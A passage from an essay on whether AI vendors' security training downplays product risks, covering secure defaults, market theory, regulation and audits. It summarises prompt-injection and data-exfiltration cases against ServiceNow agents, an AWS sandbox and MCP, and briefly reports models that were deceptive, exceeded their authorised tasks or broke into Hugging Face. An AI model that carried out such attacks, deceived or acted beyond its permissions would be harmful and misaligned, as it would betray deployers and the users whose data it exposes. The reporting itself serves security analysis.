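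Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the programme, left CISA in April 2025, a few months after another senior adviser, Jack Cable. CISA's acting director said at the time that the approach would "evolve" but that the agency still believed in the principles.

In an August 2026 review of software vulnerabilities, CISA again urged vendors to remove whole types of flaw during development. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involve kinds of flaw that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security also criticizes CISA for not explaining why years of voluntary pledges have achieved so little. These flaws are mostly coding errors, so they aren't direct evidence about default settings, but they do suggest that vendors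 can be very slow to fix well-known problems when nobody forces them to.

CISA's new strategy, published in October 2026, lists guidance on software security among its objectives. The pledge has more signers than before, but *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) reports critics' view that budget cuts have left the agency badly weakened and short of staff.

Its former leaders have moved the campaign outside government. In November 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit to press software makers to take responsibility for safety (*Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, 2026). They argue that the makers are best placed to prevent harm, but that the market rewards them for releasing products quickly.

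### What happened when Microsoft changed its login default

The best numbers on default settings come from account security and predate most current AI products. They concern multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity and so stops many attackers who have stolen or guessed a password.

Microsoft first tried to persuade business customers to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which was already available to them, but few did. Alex Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, wrote in *Introducing security defaults* (2020) that even on the most optimistic measure, only about 9% of organisations' users ever encountered it, despite plenty of marketing, tweeting and "shouting from the rooftops".

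In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on "security defaults" for new customers. These settings make every user register for MFA and block older login methods that don't support it. Administrators have to use MFA every time they sign in, and other users mostly when something looks unusual, such as a new device. By January 2020 Microsoft had enabled the defaults for more than 60,000 new organisations, and another 5,000 had opted in. Only a few hundred, probably under 1%, had opted out, mostly to use more advanced controls, although even the earliest had had the defaults for only about three months.

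Two years later, more than 30 million organisations had security defaults, and they had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall, according to Weinert (2022) in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*. Most had left the defaults on.

These are Microsoft's own data, and Microsoft didn't assign the defaults at random. Most of the organisations that had them were presumably new customers, and many were perhaps small firms or people trying out a product. An organisation with five accounts gives attackers fewer targets than a hospital with 5,000. Weinert doesn't explain how Microsoft counted compromises, but if it counted them per organisation, the difference in size would make the defaults look more effective than they are.

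Other differences could make the benefit look smaller than it is. Weinert says that companies without security experts or an IT team often have the most compromised accounts, and one would expect these companies to leave a default alone. The comparison group also seems to include the protected organisations, which narrows the gap. If they made up 30% of all customers, for example, a rate 80% below the overall average would be 85% below everyone else's. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 80%.

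It's also unclear which protection lowered the risk of compromise, because security defaults combine MFA with blocking older login methods. In 2020 Weinert linked blocking those methods to a 67% lower risk.

### MFA or the default?

A company that switched on the same protections after a training course would presumably be just as safe. The 80% figure is therefore mainly evidence about the protections, and the case for making them the default depends on how many more organisations would use them as a result.

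Suppose the protections prevent 80% of compromises in organisations that use them, and all organisations face the same risk. If persuasion gets 9% of organisations to switch the protections on, total compromises fall by about 7%. If the protections are on by default and 95% of organisations keep them, compromises fall by 76%. The 95% is hypothetical, but Microsoft's experience suggests that a difference like this is realistic.

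This still doesn't prove that defaults beat good training. Microsoft compared a default with publicity, and a course that made administrators switch on MFA before they could pass might have done much better than tweets. But as Weinert points out, many companies have no IT team, so they would have nobody to send on such a course.

### Google's automatic enrolment

By February 2022, Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification, which adds a second check to the login. Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that compromised accounts fell by 50% "among those users".

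The wording suggests that Google compared the same people before and after enrolment. SC Media, a security news site, instead reported that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. Kim, who was Google's director of account security, doesn't describe the method.

If Google compared the same accounts over time, the fall might partly reflect other changes that year, such as better blocking of suspicious logins or attackers moving on to easier targets. If it compared enrolled accounts with others, the two groups may have differed from the start, since Google decided whom to enrol. Kim presents the result as evidence for a second login step and doesn't separate the step's effect from the effect of enrolling people automatically. She also doesn't say how many people later turned the step off. Many of these accounts belonged to private individuals, so the result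 is weaker evidence about companies than Microsoft's.

Google's figure still supports the modest conclusion that a vendor can add a protection to 150 million accounts without waiting for their owners to act, and that compromises among those accounts were much lower on either reading. Microsoft's figures also show that organisations tend to keep such a protection. Both companies counted actual compromises, so their figures are evidence about harm, unlike the vendors' training totals. I trust the direction of both results much more than the exact percentages.

 

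### From default to requirement

A new default doesn't automatically reach existing customers. Organisations that had joined Microsoft before October 2019 kept their old settings, and Microsoft only began extending security defaults to them in mid-2022. It started with those that had never changed their security settings and didn't rely on older login methods, and it expected the rollout to protect another 60 million accounts. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or opt out. Correcting the flaw "once for everyone" took years, partly because a sudden change can lock people out of systems they need.

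Microsoft has since gone further and says that by November 2025 it had made MFA mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud platform. It gives no figure for the effect on compromises. Google had already required two-step verification for more than 2 million YouTube creators by 2022. A requirement protects even the customers who would have opted out, and it fits CISA's view that it is often best to build in the safe option and offer no setting.

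Making MFA mandatory makes sense because hardly any organisation has a good reason to let administrators log in with only a password. Few AI settings are this simple. How strict a content filter should be, or what permissions an agent should have, depends on the job.

### Decisions that a default can't make

MFA would help protect the account that the shop uses to manage its chatbot. It would not stop a visitor from typing a prompt injection into the chat window, because the chatbot is meant to be open to strangers. Restricting the chatbot's access would help, but no default setting can identify which of the shop's records are sensitive.

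Defaults also can't settle whether a use is appropriate. A hospital might reasonably let staff draft appointment letters with an AI assistant but forbid them to use it for drug doses, even though the product and its settings are the same. The vendor could make the assistant ask for approval before sending a letter, but the hospital would still have to choose a reviewer who knows enough to spot a mistake and has time to read the letter properly.

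Handling incidents also takes people. Google Cloud admits that responsibilities for this "aren't easily defined" and that many require the provider and customer to work together. A vendor can keep logs of what the chatbot disclosed by default, but someone at the shop has to read them, decide whether to take the chatbot offline and tell the affected customers. Safe defaults would give staff fewer settings to learn, which would leave the shop more time to train them for this work.

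## The case that vendors play down the risks of their own products

Critics of vendor training argue that a company that earns money when customers use its AI has little to gain from teaching them how the AI fails. They don't usually accuse vendors of lying. Buyers can't see how safe a product is, so vendors compete on features, and the deployer bears much of the harm when something goes wrong. Vendors also pay for training out of budgets meant to increase sales and use, and a frank account of the risks can slow a sale.

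### When buyers can't see safety

*The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970), is the best-known account of markets where buyers can't see quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, applied the "market for lemons" argument to computer security in 2001. He imagines 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart would pay about $2,000. Nobody sells a $3,000 car for that, so only lemons come to market, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

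Akerlof shows that trade can stop altogether. In his model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars they value at p or less, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

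The AI market still functions because buyers can see much of what they are getting. A shop can find out in an afternoon how well a chatbot answers questions about orders, but it can't easily find out how the chatbot behaves under attack. Published information doesn't help much, as Staufer and colleagues found for AI agents. For AI, the theory therefore makes the narrower prediction that vendors will spend freely on qualities that show in a demonstration and too little on those that don't.

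Buyers surveyed for a Fortune article (2026) worried about data leaks and had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. They wanted to see a product work on their own data before committing to it. But a trial like that mostly shows whether the product does its job, and gives little evidence of whether an outsider could trick it.

Akerlof's theory assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes Anderson's use of it, arguing that security vendors are as ill-informed as their customers. This is partly true of AI vendors, who keep discovering new ways for their models to fail. A vendor can't teach customers about a risk it hasn't found, so the remedy in that case is more testing rather than more honesty. But ignorance is a poor excuse once a researcher has reported the weakness.

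### Who pays when the product fails

Anderson expects trouble wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. His example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

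An AI vendor has some of the same protection as those European banks. It controls how well its model resists attacks, but the deployer has to face the customers, as the airline with the misleading chatbot did. In the Newsweek opinion piece *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) complains that vendors sell the licence and then leave the buyer with the training and the risk. She wants vendors to share accountability for the results they promise.

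Anderson argues that it can be rational for a company that owns a software platform to release it early and leave users to deal with the security problems, because the company needs outside developers to build on the platform and strict security makes their work harder. In *Security Economics*, his 2012 look back at the field, he applies this to Windows, which he thinks was insecure because Microsoft had to win over developers. AI vendors are in much the same position, since they want developers to build on their models rather than a competitor's.

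The claim about training budgets is harder to check because vendors don't generally publish them. Their programmes are closely tied to sales, though. Anthropic's head of partnerships speaks for its certifications, which help partners rise through its tiers. Fortune advises AI founders to treat buyers' uncertainty as an opportunity and to educate them, so education is also a way of selling. This doesn't make the lessons false, but if a vendor judges a course by how much more people use the product afterwards, the course writer will be tempted to focus on what the product can do rather than its risks.

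Whether frankness reduces sales is also uncertain. A hospital that learns in the first lesson that strangers can trick its new assistant might delay the purchase while its lawyers consider the risk, but it might also trust the vendor more for disclosing it. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* describes trust as a major obstacle to companies' adoption of AI and suggests that vendors publish their security problems partly to overcome it.

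### Silence, vague warnings and blame

A vendor can play down a risk in three ways, and each has a different remedy.

| Failing | How it might look in a course for the shop's developers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: the vendor leaves the risk out | Nobody mentions that a customer's message can contain instructions to the chatbot | Disclosure, and an outsider who checks what is missing |
| Vague warning: the vendor mentions the risk but not what to do about it | "Beware of prompt injection", with no advice on which permissions to remove | Better teaching, with steps and exercises |
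| Blame: the vendor presents a flaw in its design as the customer's error | Developers learn to work around an unsafe feature that the vendor could have fixed | A change to the product |

More training can fix a vendor's silence or vagueness about risks, but it tends to shift more of the blame for the product's flaws onto deployers. If a vendor teaches everyone to work around a flaw, the flaw starts to look normal, and a deployer who forgets the workaround looks negligent.

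It is sometimes unclear whether a weakness is a design flaw or a customer's mistake. A reasonable test is whether the vendor could have made the product safer at moderate cost without removing something customers need. Three recent disputes illustrate this test. In each, researchers reported a weakness and the vendor called it intended or expected.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal work such as IT requests. In 2025 AppOmni, a security company, reported a weakness in ServiceNow's AI agents, called Now Assist. By default, these agents could find and recruit one another. An attacker could plant text in a record that led a harmless agent to enlist a more powerful one, which could then change other records or email their contents to an outsider. This worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.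 The agents normally acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the task, rather than those of the person who had planted the text (The Hacker News, 2025).

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended. It did not change the product but updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly.

The company's position is defensible. Customers presumably buy a team of agents so that the agents can share work, and AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, acknowledges that the attack depended entirely on settings that customers can control. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* quotes his complaint that these settings "are easy to overlook". AppOmni also stands to gain from the alarm because it sells protection against this kind of agent behaviour, according to SecurityBrief UK.

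Still, ServiceNow could have kept the feature but turned it off by default. Its original documentation gave at best a vague warning, and by keeping the feature on by default, the company left administrators to discover the problem themselves, which they can now do by reading the new documentation. None of these accounts mentions a change to ServiceNow's courses.

### AWS's sandbox

The dispute over AWS gives the critics better evidence. AWS sells a tool that lets AI agents run code, with a "Sandbox" mode meant to cut that code off from the outside world. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) says AWS originally advertised this mode as providing "complete isolation". BeyondTrust found that code in the sandbox could still make DNS queries, which look up the numerical addresses of websites, and that an attacker could use these queries to send data out.

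According to a press report reposted on longform.social, BeyondTrust told AWS about the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it days later because of unspecified "other factors", and decided in December not to fix the problem. It called the behaviour "intended functionality" and corrected its documentation. The researcher received a $100 gift card for the AWS merchandise shop.

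In AWS's defence, an attacker would first have to influence the code that the agent runs. What the attacker could steal would then depend on the tool's read permissions, which customers can restrict. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records no actual harm.

But the original description was worse than none, because a developer who had studied it would have trusted the sandbox more than one who had never read it. A course that repeated it would have taught attendees something false. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the corrected documentation describes limited network access and states that Sandbox mode allows DNS lookups. The correction gave customers accurate information but left them to deal with the consequences.

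BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. By 22 April AWS had taken further steps, and BeyondTrust confirmed that data could no longer leave by this route. AWS could evidently change the behaviour, though the withdrawn fix suggests that doing so wasn't simple. Publicity seems to have contributed to the change.

### Anthropic's connection standard

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to tools and databases. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it, and that Anthropic has donated it to a foundation. OX Security found a weakness in one of MCP's connection methods, which starts a program on the local computer. If a developer's application passes a stranger's input to this method without checking it, the stranger may be able to run commands on that computer.

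Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". OX says Anthropic also made developers responsible for checking input, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record.

Other companies gave OX similar answers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. The makers of FastMCP, another developer tool, said that the method starts a program "by design".

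This is the most evenly balanced of the three disputes. The connection method is meant to start programs, and a developer who lets strangers choose the program has made a serious mistake. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a blog post by a software maintainer, criticises reports that assume somebody has already broken in and then present normal behaviour as a flaw. One such report blamed a web framework for what would happen if a developer ignored all security practices.

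On the other hand, OX's research uncovered more than ten security flaws rated high or critical, in products from many teams. When that many developers make the same mistake, the design probably leads them into it. A safer default in the shared code might have protected all of those products, but it could also have broken applications that depend on the current behaviour.

After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its documentation to advise that adapters using this method "should be used with caution". The warning is too vague to tell developers what to do differently. Anthropic's developer exam is more useful because it covers least privilege, which would limit the damage if an attacker got in.

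### How common these disputes are

Three disputes are too few to show how often vendors respond this way, and the ones that make the news are likely to be those where the vendor refused to act. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle outsiders' reports of security weaknesses. It found that 36% had no public channel for such reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

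Vendors that mention AI risks treat some kinds more seriously than others. Nearly all accept reports of familiar problems such as unauthorised access to data. In their policies, vendors accept prompt injection as a reportable weakness in 10 of 14 mentions and exclude it in the other 4. They accept jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, in only 3 mentions and exclude it in 8. They accept hallucination, where the model makes things up, in only 1 of 7 mentions.

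Seven vendors gave expected model behaviour as a reason for exclusion from their bounties. Others gave more practical reasons. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, and OpenAI said that some problems can't be fixed directly. These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty for each report, but they are also good reasons to teach deployers about the problem, because deployers will have to deal with any weakness the vendor can't fix.

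Piao and colleagues also identify nine vendors that actively encourage reports about AI, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A vendor can therefore be unusually open to criticism and still dismiss a particular report, as Anthropic did with one about MCP.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Other industries have more experience with sellers who shape safety training. One of the worst cases is Boeing's 737 MAX, which a US House committee investigated and reported on in 2020. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need only a short computer course to fly the MAX, because simulator training costs money and takes pilots off the schedule. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

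Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. It got the aviation regulator to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in 2017 it talked the Indonesian airline Lion Air out of simulator training. MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air MAX in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, which killed 346 people in all.

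Boeing did not tell pilots about its MCAS flight-control software before the first crash. Afterward, it pointed them to an existing emergency procedure, which came close to blaming the crew. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

Boeing sold the MAX partly on how little pilots would have to learn, and an AI vendor can likewise win customers by making its product seem easy to adopt. But AI vendors promote their courses, whereas Boeing resisted training because its customers would have had to pay for it. Boeing also misled a regulator that had to approve the training, and most AI products need no such approval. The case shows how far a seller may go when training threatens a sale, but it doesn't show that AI vendors behave this way.

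### Opioid makers and the education of doctors

Drug companies have long paid for doctors' education. According to Art Van Zee's 2009 history of OxyContin's marketing, Purdue Pharma funded more than 20,000 educational programmes on pain after launching the painkiller in 1996. The company's sales staff told doctors that the risk of addiction was below 1%. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to a federal charge and admitted that employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers.

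In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make this kind of funding useful. It required makers of long-acting opioids to pay for courses on safe prescribing, but it wrote the outline itself and left the teaching to accredited education providers. Doctors did not have to attend. The programme aimed to train 80,000 prescribers by March 2015, but fewer than half that many had finished a course by then.

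Heyward and colleagues reviewed the programme in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2020, using thousands of pages of FDA documents. They concluded that, after five years, neither the FDA nor the manufacturers could tell whether the programme had reduced inappropriate prescribing or improved patients' health. Stronger study designs could have given a better answer, but nobody had used them.

Purdue's early programmes resemble vendor-run AI training more closely than the FDA's programme does, because the seller influenced the message and earned more as customers used more of the product. The comparison is harsh, since an AI assistant that drafts letters is very different from an addictive drug, and AI courses do warn about errors and attacks. Outsiders controlled the content of the FDA's programme, but its weak results suggest that outside control isn't enough if hardly anyone attends and nobody measures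 what happens afterwards.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In 2008 a surgeon in Washington state removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon had taken Intuitive's training and done two such operations under supervision, and this was his first unsupervised one. Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and avoid obese patients, but Taylor was obese. The operation went badly, and he died four years later.

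His family sued, arguing among other things that Intuitive had failed to give adequate warnings. A jury cleared the company in 2013. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough. The court disagreed, partly because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and needs to know the risks to do that well. It didn't rule on whether the training had been good enough.

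This case comes closest to the structure of AI deployment. The surgeon is like a partner's certified developer, and the hospital is like the deployer. Since only partners' staff can take Anthropic's exams, a warning could easily reach the developer but not the deployer. The comparison is weaker in other ways. A surgeon stays in control throughout an operation, while a partner may leave once the chatbot is running, and anyone at the deployer can read an AI vendor's public documentation. The ruling also concerned a medical device under one state's product liability law.

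### Why vendors might be candid anyway

Vendors' defenders can point out that Akerlof himself names institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. AI vendors sell subscriptions, so their customers can do this at each renewal, and many of the buyers in Fortune's survey weren't sure they would renew even the tools they used every day.

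This only works, though, if the customer knows whose fault the failure was. If the shop believes its own developer caused a leak by overlooking a setting, it will blame the developer and renew the contract. A vendor that calls a weakness intended behaviour therefore protects its reputation as well as its budget. Switching can also be expensive, as Anderson and Sweeney point out, and a customer that can't afford to leave has little to threaten the vendor with.

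Liability has similar limits. It gives vendors a reason to warn customers, but a short warning in the documentation may protect the vendor without making anyone safer. A rare disaster can also seem distant to someone trying to close a sale. Boeing had a famous brand, repeat customers and enormous potential liability, and it still chose the cheaper pilot training for the 737 MAX.

Guarantees would be more convincing because they move the risk to the vendor. A vendor confident in its sandbox could promise to compensate customers for any data that leaks from it. The shared responsibility model mostly leaves that risk with the customer.

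The best evidence that vendors don't play down risks is what they publish about themselves. IBM reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed incidents in 2026 involving their own models during testing. IBM's experts think these models were pursuing their assigned goals too aggressively under unusual conditions. Forrester calls such openness both marketing and a welcome change in an industry where vendors seldom admit to flaws unless a government makes them.

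A safety decision that costs a vendor money is hard to explain as marketing. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but it had still given up a planned launch over a problem that most customers would have struggled to detect, which is the opposite of what the lemons theory predicts.

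OpenAI has also asked for mandatory safety rules and supported a California bill on independent safety assessments, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). A company that meant to hide its risks would have little reason to want this, although rules that bind every competitor would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for OpenAI. In the same article, the analyst Kashyap Kompella argues that competition pushes AI companies to continue even when some of their researchers think the risks are becoming very serious.

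The strong version of the critics' case is therefore wrong, since the leading vendors do publish embarrassing findings and at least one has held back a product. But vendors can still be vague about the risks of features they currently sell, even when they are frank about the dangers of AI in general. Most of their disclosures concern how powerful models behave in tests, while a shop needs to know which setting will expose its order database. OpenAI protected customers from GPT-6.1 Astra by shelving it, but that did not teach them how to configure its other models.

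### Do disclosures reach the people taking the courses?

Even a frank disclosure helps only the people who see it. In the three disputes, the vendors put their corrections in technical documentation, where a security specialist might look but a hospital clerk or project manager almost certainly wouldn't. Even a developer who had read the page before launch would have no particular reason to read it again.

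Courses could close this gap, since both OpenAI and Anthropic can update theirs quickly. Anthropic could use its annual renewal to tell certified developers about weaknesses found since their exam. AWS's certifications last three years, so a developer who passed an AWS exam before BeyondTrust's report could still believe in "complete isolation" long after AWS dropped the claim. Vendors could fix this cheaply by emailing certificate holders whenever they correct a safety claim and telling them what to check in systems already running.

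## The case for independent standards and legal duties

People who want independent standards are happy for vendors to teach, but they want someone else to decide what a course must cover and to test what people learned. Similarly, driving schools can teach for profit because they don't decide who gets a licence.

The test matters as much as the syllabus. The FDA's opioid courses had an outside syllabus, but nobody could tell whether they improved prescribing.

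The UK government has adopted part of this idea. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a think-tank brief, describes a programme in which Google, Microsoft and IBM help to train 10 million workers by 2030. Skills England, a government agency, wrote a benchmark for the content, and a free government site hosts short industry courses assessed against it. Learners earn a government-backed badge for finishing the courses, so there is little independent testing of what they have learned.

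### The EU's training duty

The EU AI Act makes AI training a legal duty for companies across the economy. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has applied to companies that deploy AI systems and to the providers that develop them or sell them under their own name. It originally required both groups to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf, such as contractors.

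The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They still have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. The stated reason for the change is that a strict duty wouldn't suit every company and would burden small ones most. The European Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

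A vendor's course can count towards Article 4. Germany's regulator allows external training and requires no certificate or standard format (Bundesnetzagentur, *AI literacy*). But the course will seldom be enough by itself, because the vendor doesn't know the deployer's circumstances. It might teach a hospital clerk to check an AI's letters for mistakes, but it won't cover which uses that hospital forbids or whom to call when a letter reaches the wrong patient.

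Giving staff the manual probably isn't enough either. In questions and answers that Spain's AI agency, AESIA, republished as *Article 4*, the Commission warns that relying on a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. Even a company that uses ChatGPT only to write adverts should tell its staff about hallucination. These answers predate the softer wording, so regulators may now accept less.

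Article 4 gives advocates of outside standards only some of what they want, because it makes training compulsory but doesn't set its content or require a test. The Bundesnetzagentur advises companies to record their training and evaluate it regularly. Travers Smith, a law firm, thinks regulators are more likely to treat poor training as an aggravating factor in other breaches than to punish it on its own.

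### Instructions and oversight for high-risk AI

The Act requires much more of companies that sell or use high-risk AI, which includes systems for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The shop's chatbot and the hospital's letter-drafting assistant probably aren't high-risk, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that AI agents don't automatically qualify. But if the hospital used AI to sort job applications, the hospital and the provider would each have specific duties.

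The provider would have to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and security, how people should oversee it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or rights. This addresses the complaint that vendors stay silent about risks or mention them vaguely. A provider whose instructions promised "complete isolation" for a leaky sandbox would be breaking the law, even if it later corrected its web page.

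The hospital would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires it to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The mention of authority is welcome, because a well-trained recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the AI's ranking can't prevent much harm. If the hospital had reason to think the system was dangerous even when used correctly, it would have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

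None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed them.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk AI | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
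| Correct use, oversight and logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk AI | The same dates as Article 13 |

The rules mostly don't apply to systems already in use on those dates until someone significantly changes their design. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Act also requires little outside checking. Most providers of AI for the listed uses will assess their own compliance, and the European Union currently foresees a role for independent assessment bodies only in biometric systems, such as face recognition. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known "limitations and failure modes", unless the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might therefore be enough to avoid this duty.

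Enforcement has been slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The EU's AI Office can now inspect and fine the companies it supervises, including those that make both a model and the product built on it, but it has to find out about a problem first. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the politician Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

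### Exams for people and audits for companies

Independent bodies also offer AI exams. ISACA has supervised exams in auditing AI and in managing AI security, mostly for people who already hold an established qualification in the field. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has an exam in AI governance that anyone can take. Both test general principles and law, so passing is weak evidence that somebody can configure Claude or Copilot safely.

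ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, assign responsibilities, make sure its staff are competent and keep records of this work. Certification is voluntary. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on learn.iio.space, which sells AI courses, puts the cost of an audit and certificate at about €5,000 to €15,000 for a small or medium-sized company. The auditor checks that the company has a sensible process and follows it, so a company could pass with a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses, as long as it had assessed the risk and recorded a decision about it.

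AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for AI agents, published the standard in 2025. Certification combines an outside audit of a company's safeguards with repeated attempts to make its agent misbehave.

| Scheme | Who writes it | Who checks | What the check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AI exams | ISACA | ISACA | A person's knowledge of AI audit or security management |
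| IAPP's AI governance exam | IAPP | IAPP | A person's knowledge of AI law and governance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of two international standards bodies | A certification body that the company hires | A company's processes and records |
| AIUC-1 | An insurance startup | An outside auditor and technical testers | A company's safeguards and its running agent |

For the shop's chatbot, the AIUC-1 approach would be the most informative, because a tester could ask the chatbot for other customers' addresses. But if a developer connects a new database the following week, the certificate no longer describes the current system. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might not find the leak, but it could show whether anyone at the shop reviews such changes. A deployer with enough money might reasonably want both.

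### Evidence from factories

The best studies of whether outside checks reduce harm come from fields other than AI and computing. California's workplace safety regulator inspects some employers in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Because the regulator chose at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to more careful employers volunteering for inspection.

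Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat were required to have their pollution audited, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, picked at random. The researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

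The Gujarat result should worry anyone who relies on AI certificates, because companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their own auditors. Accreditation, in which a national body supervises the auditors, provides some protection, but an auditor who fails too many clients may still lose business to a more lenient one. AI assessors also have fewer agreed measurements to make than factory inspectors, who can measure smoke or count missing guardrails.

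### Cyber Essentials

The closest comparison for AI is Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that has certified companies' basic computer security since 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the company's systems.

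The protections themselves work well against common attacks. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such and colleagues, 2019) used the networks of four small companies to examine 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit with widely available tools. The five protections fully or partly protected against nearly all of them.

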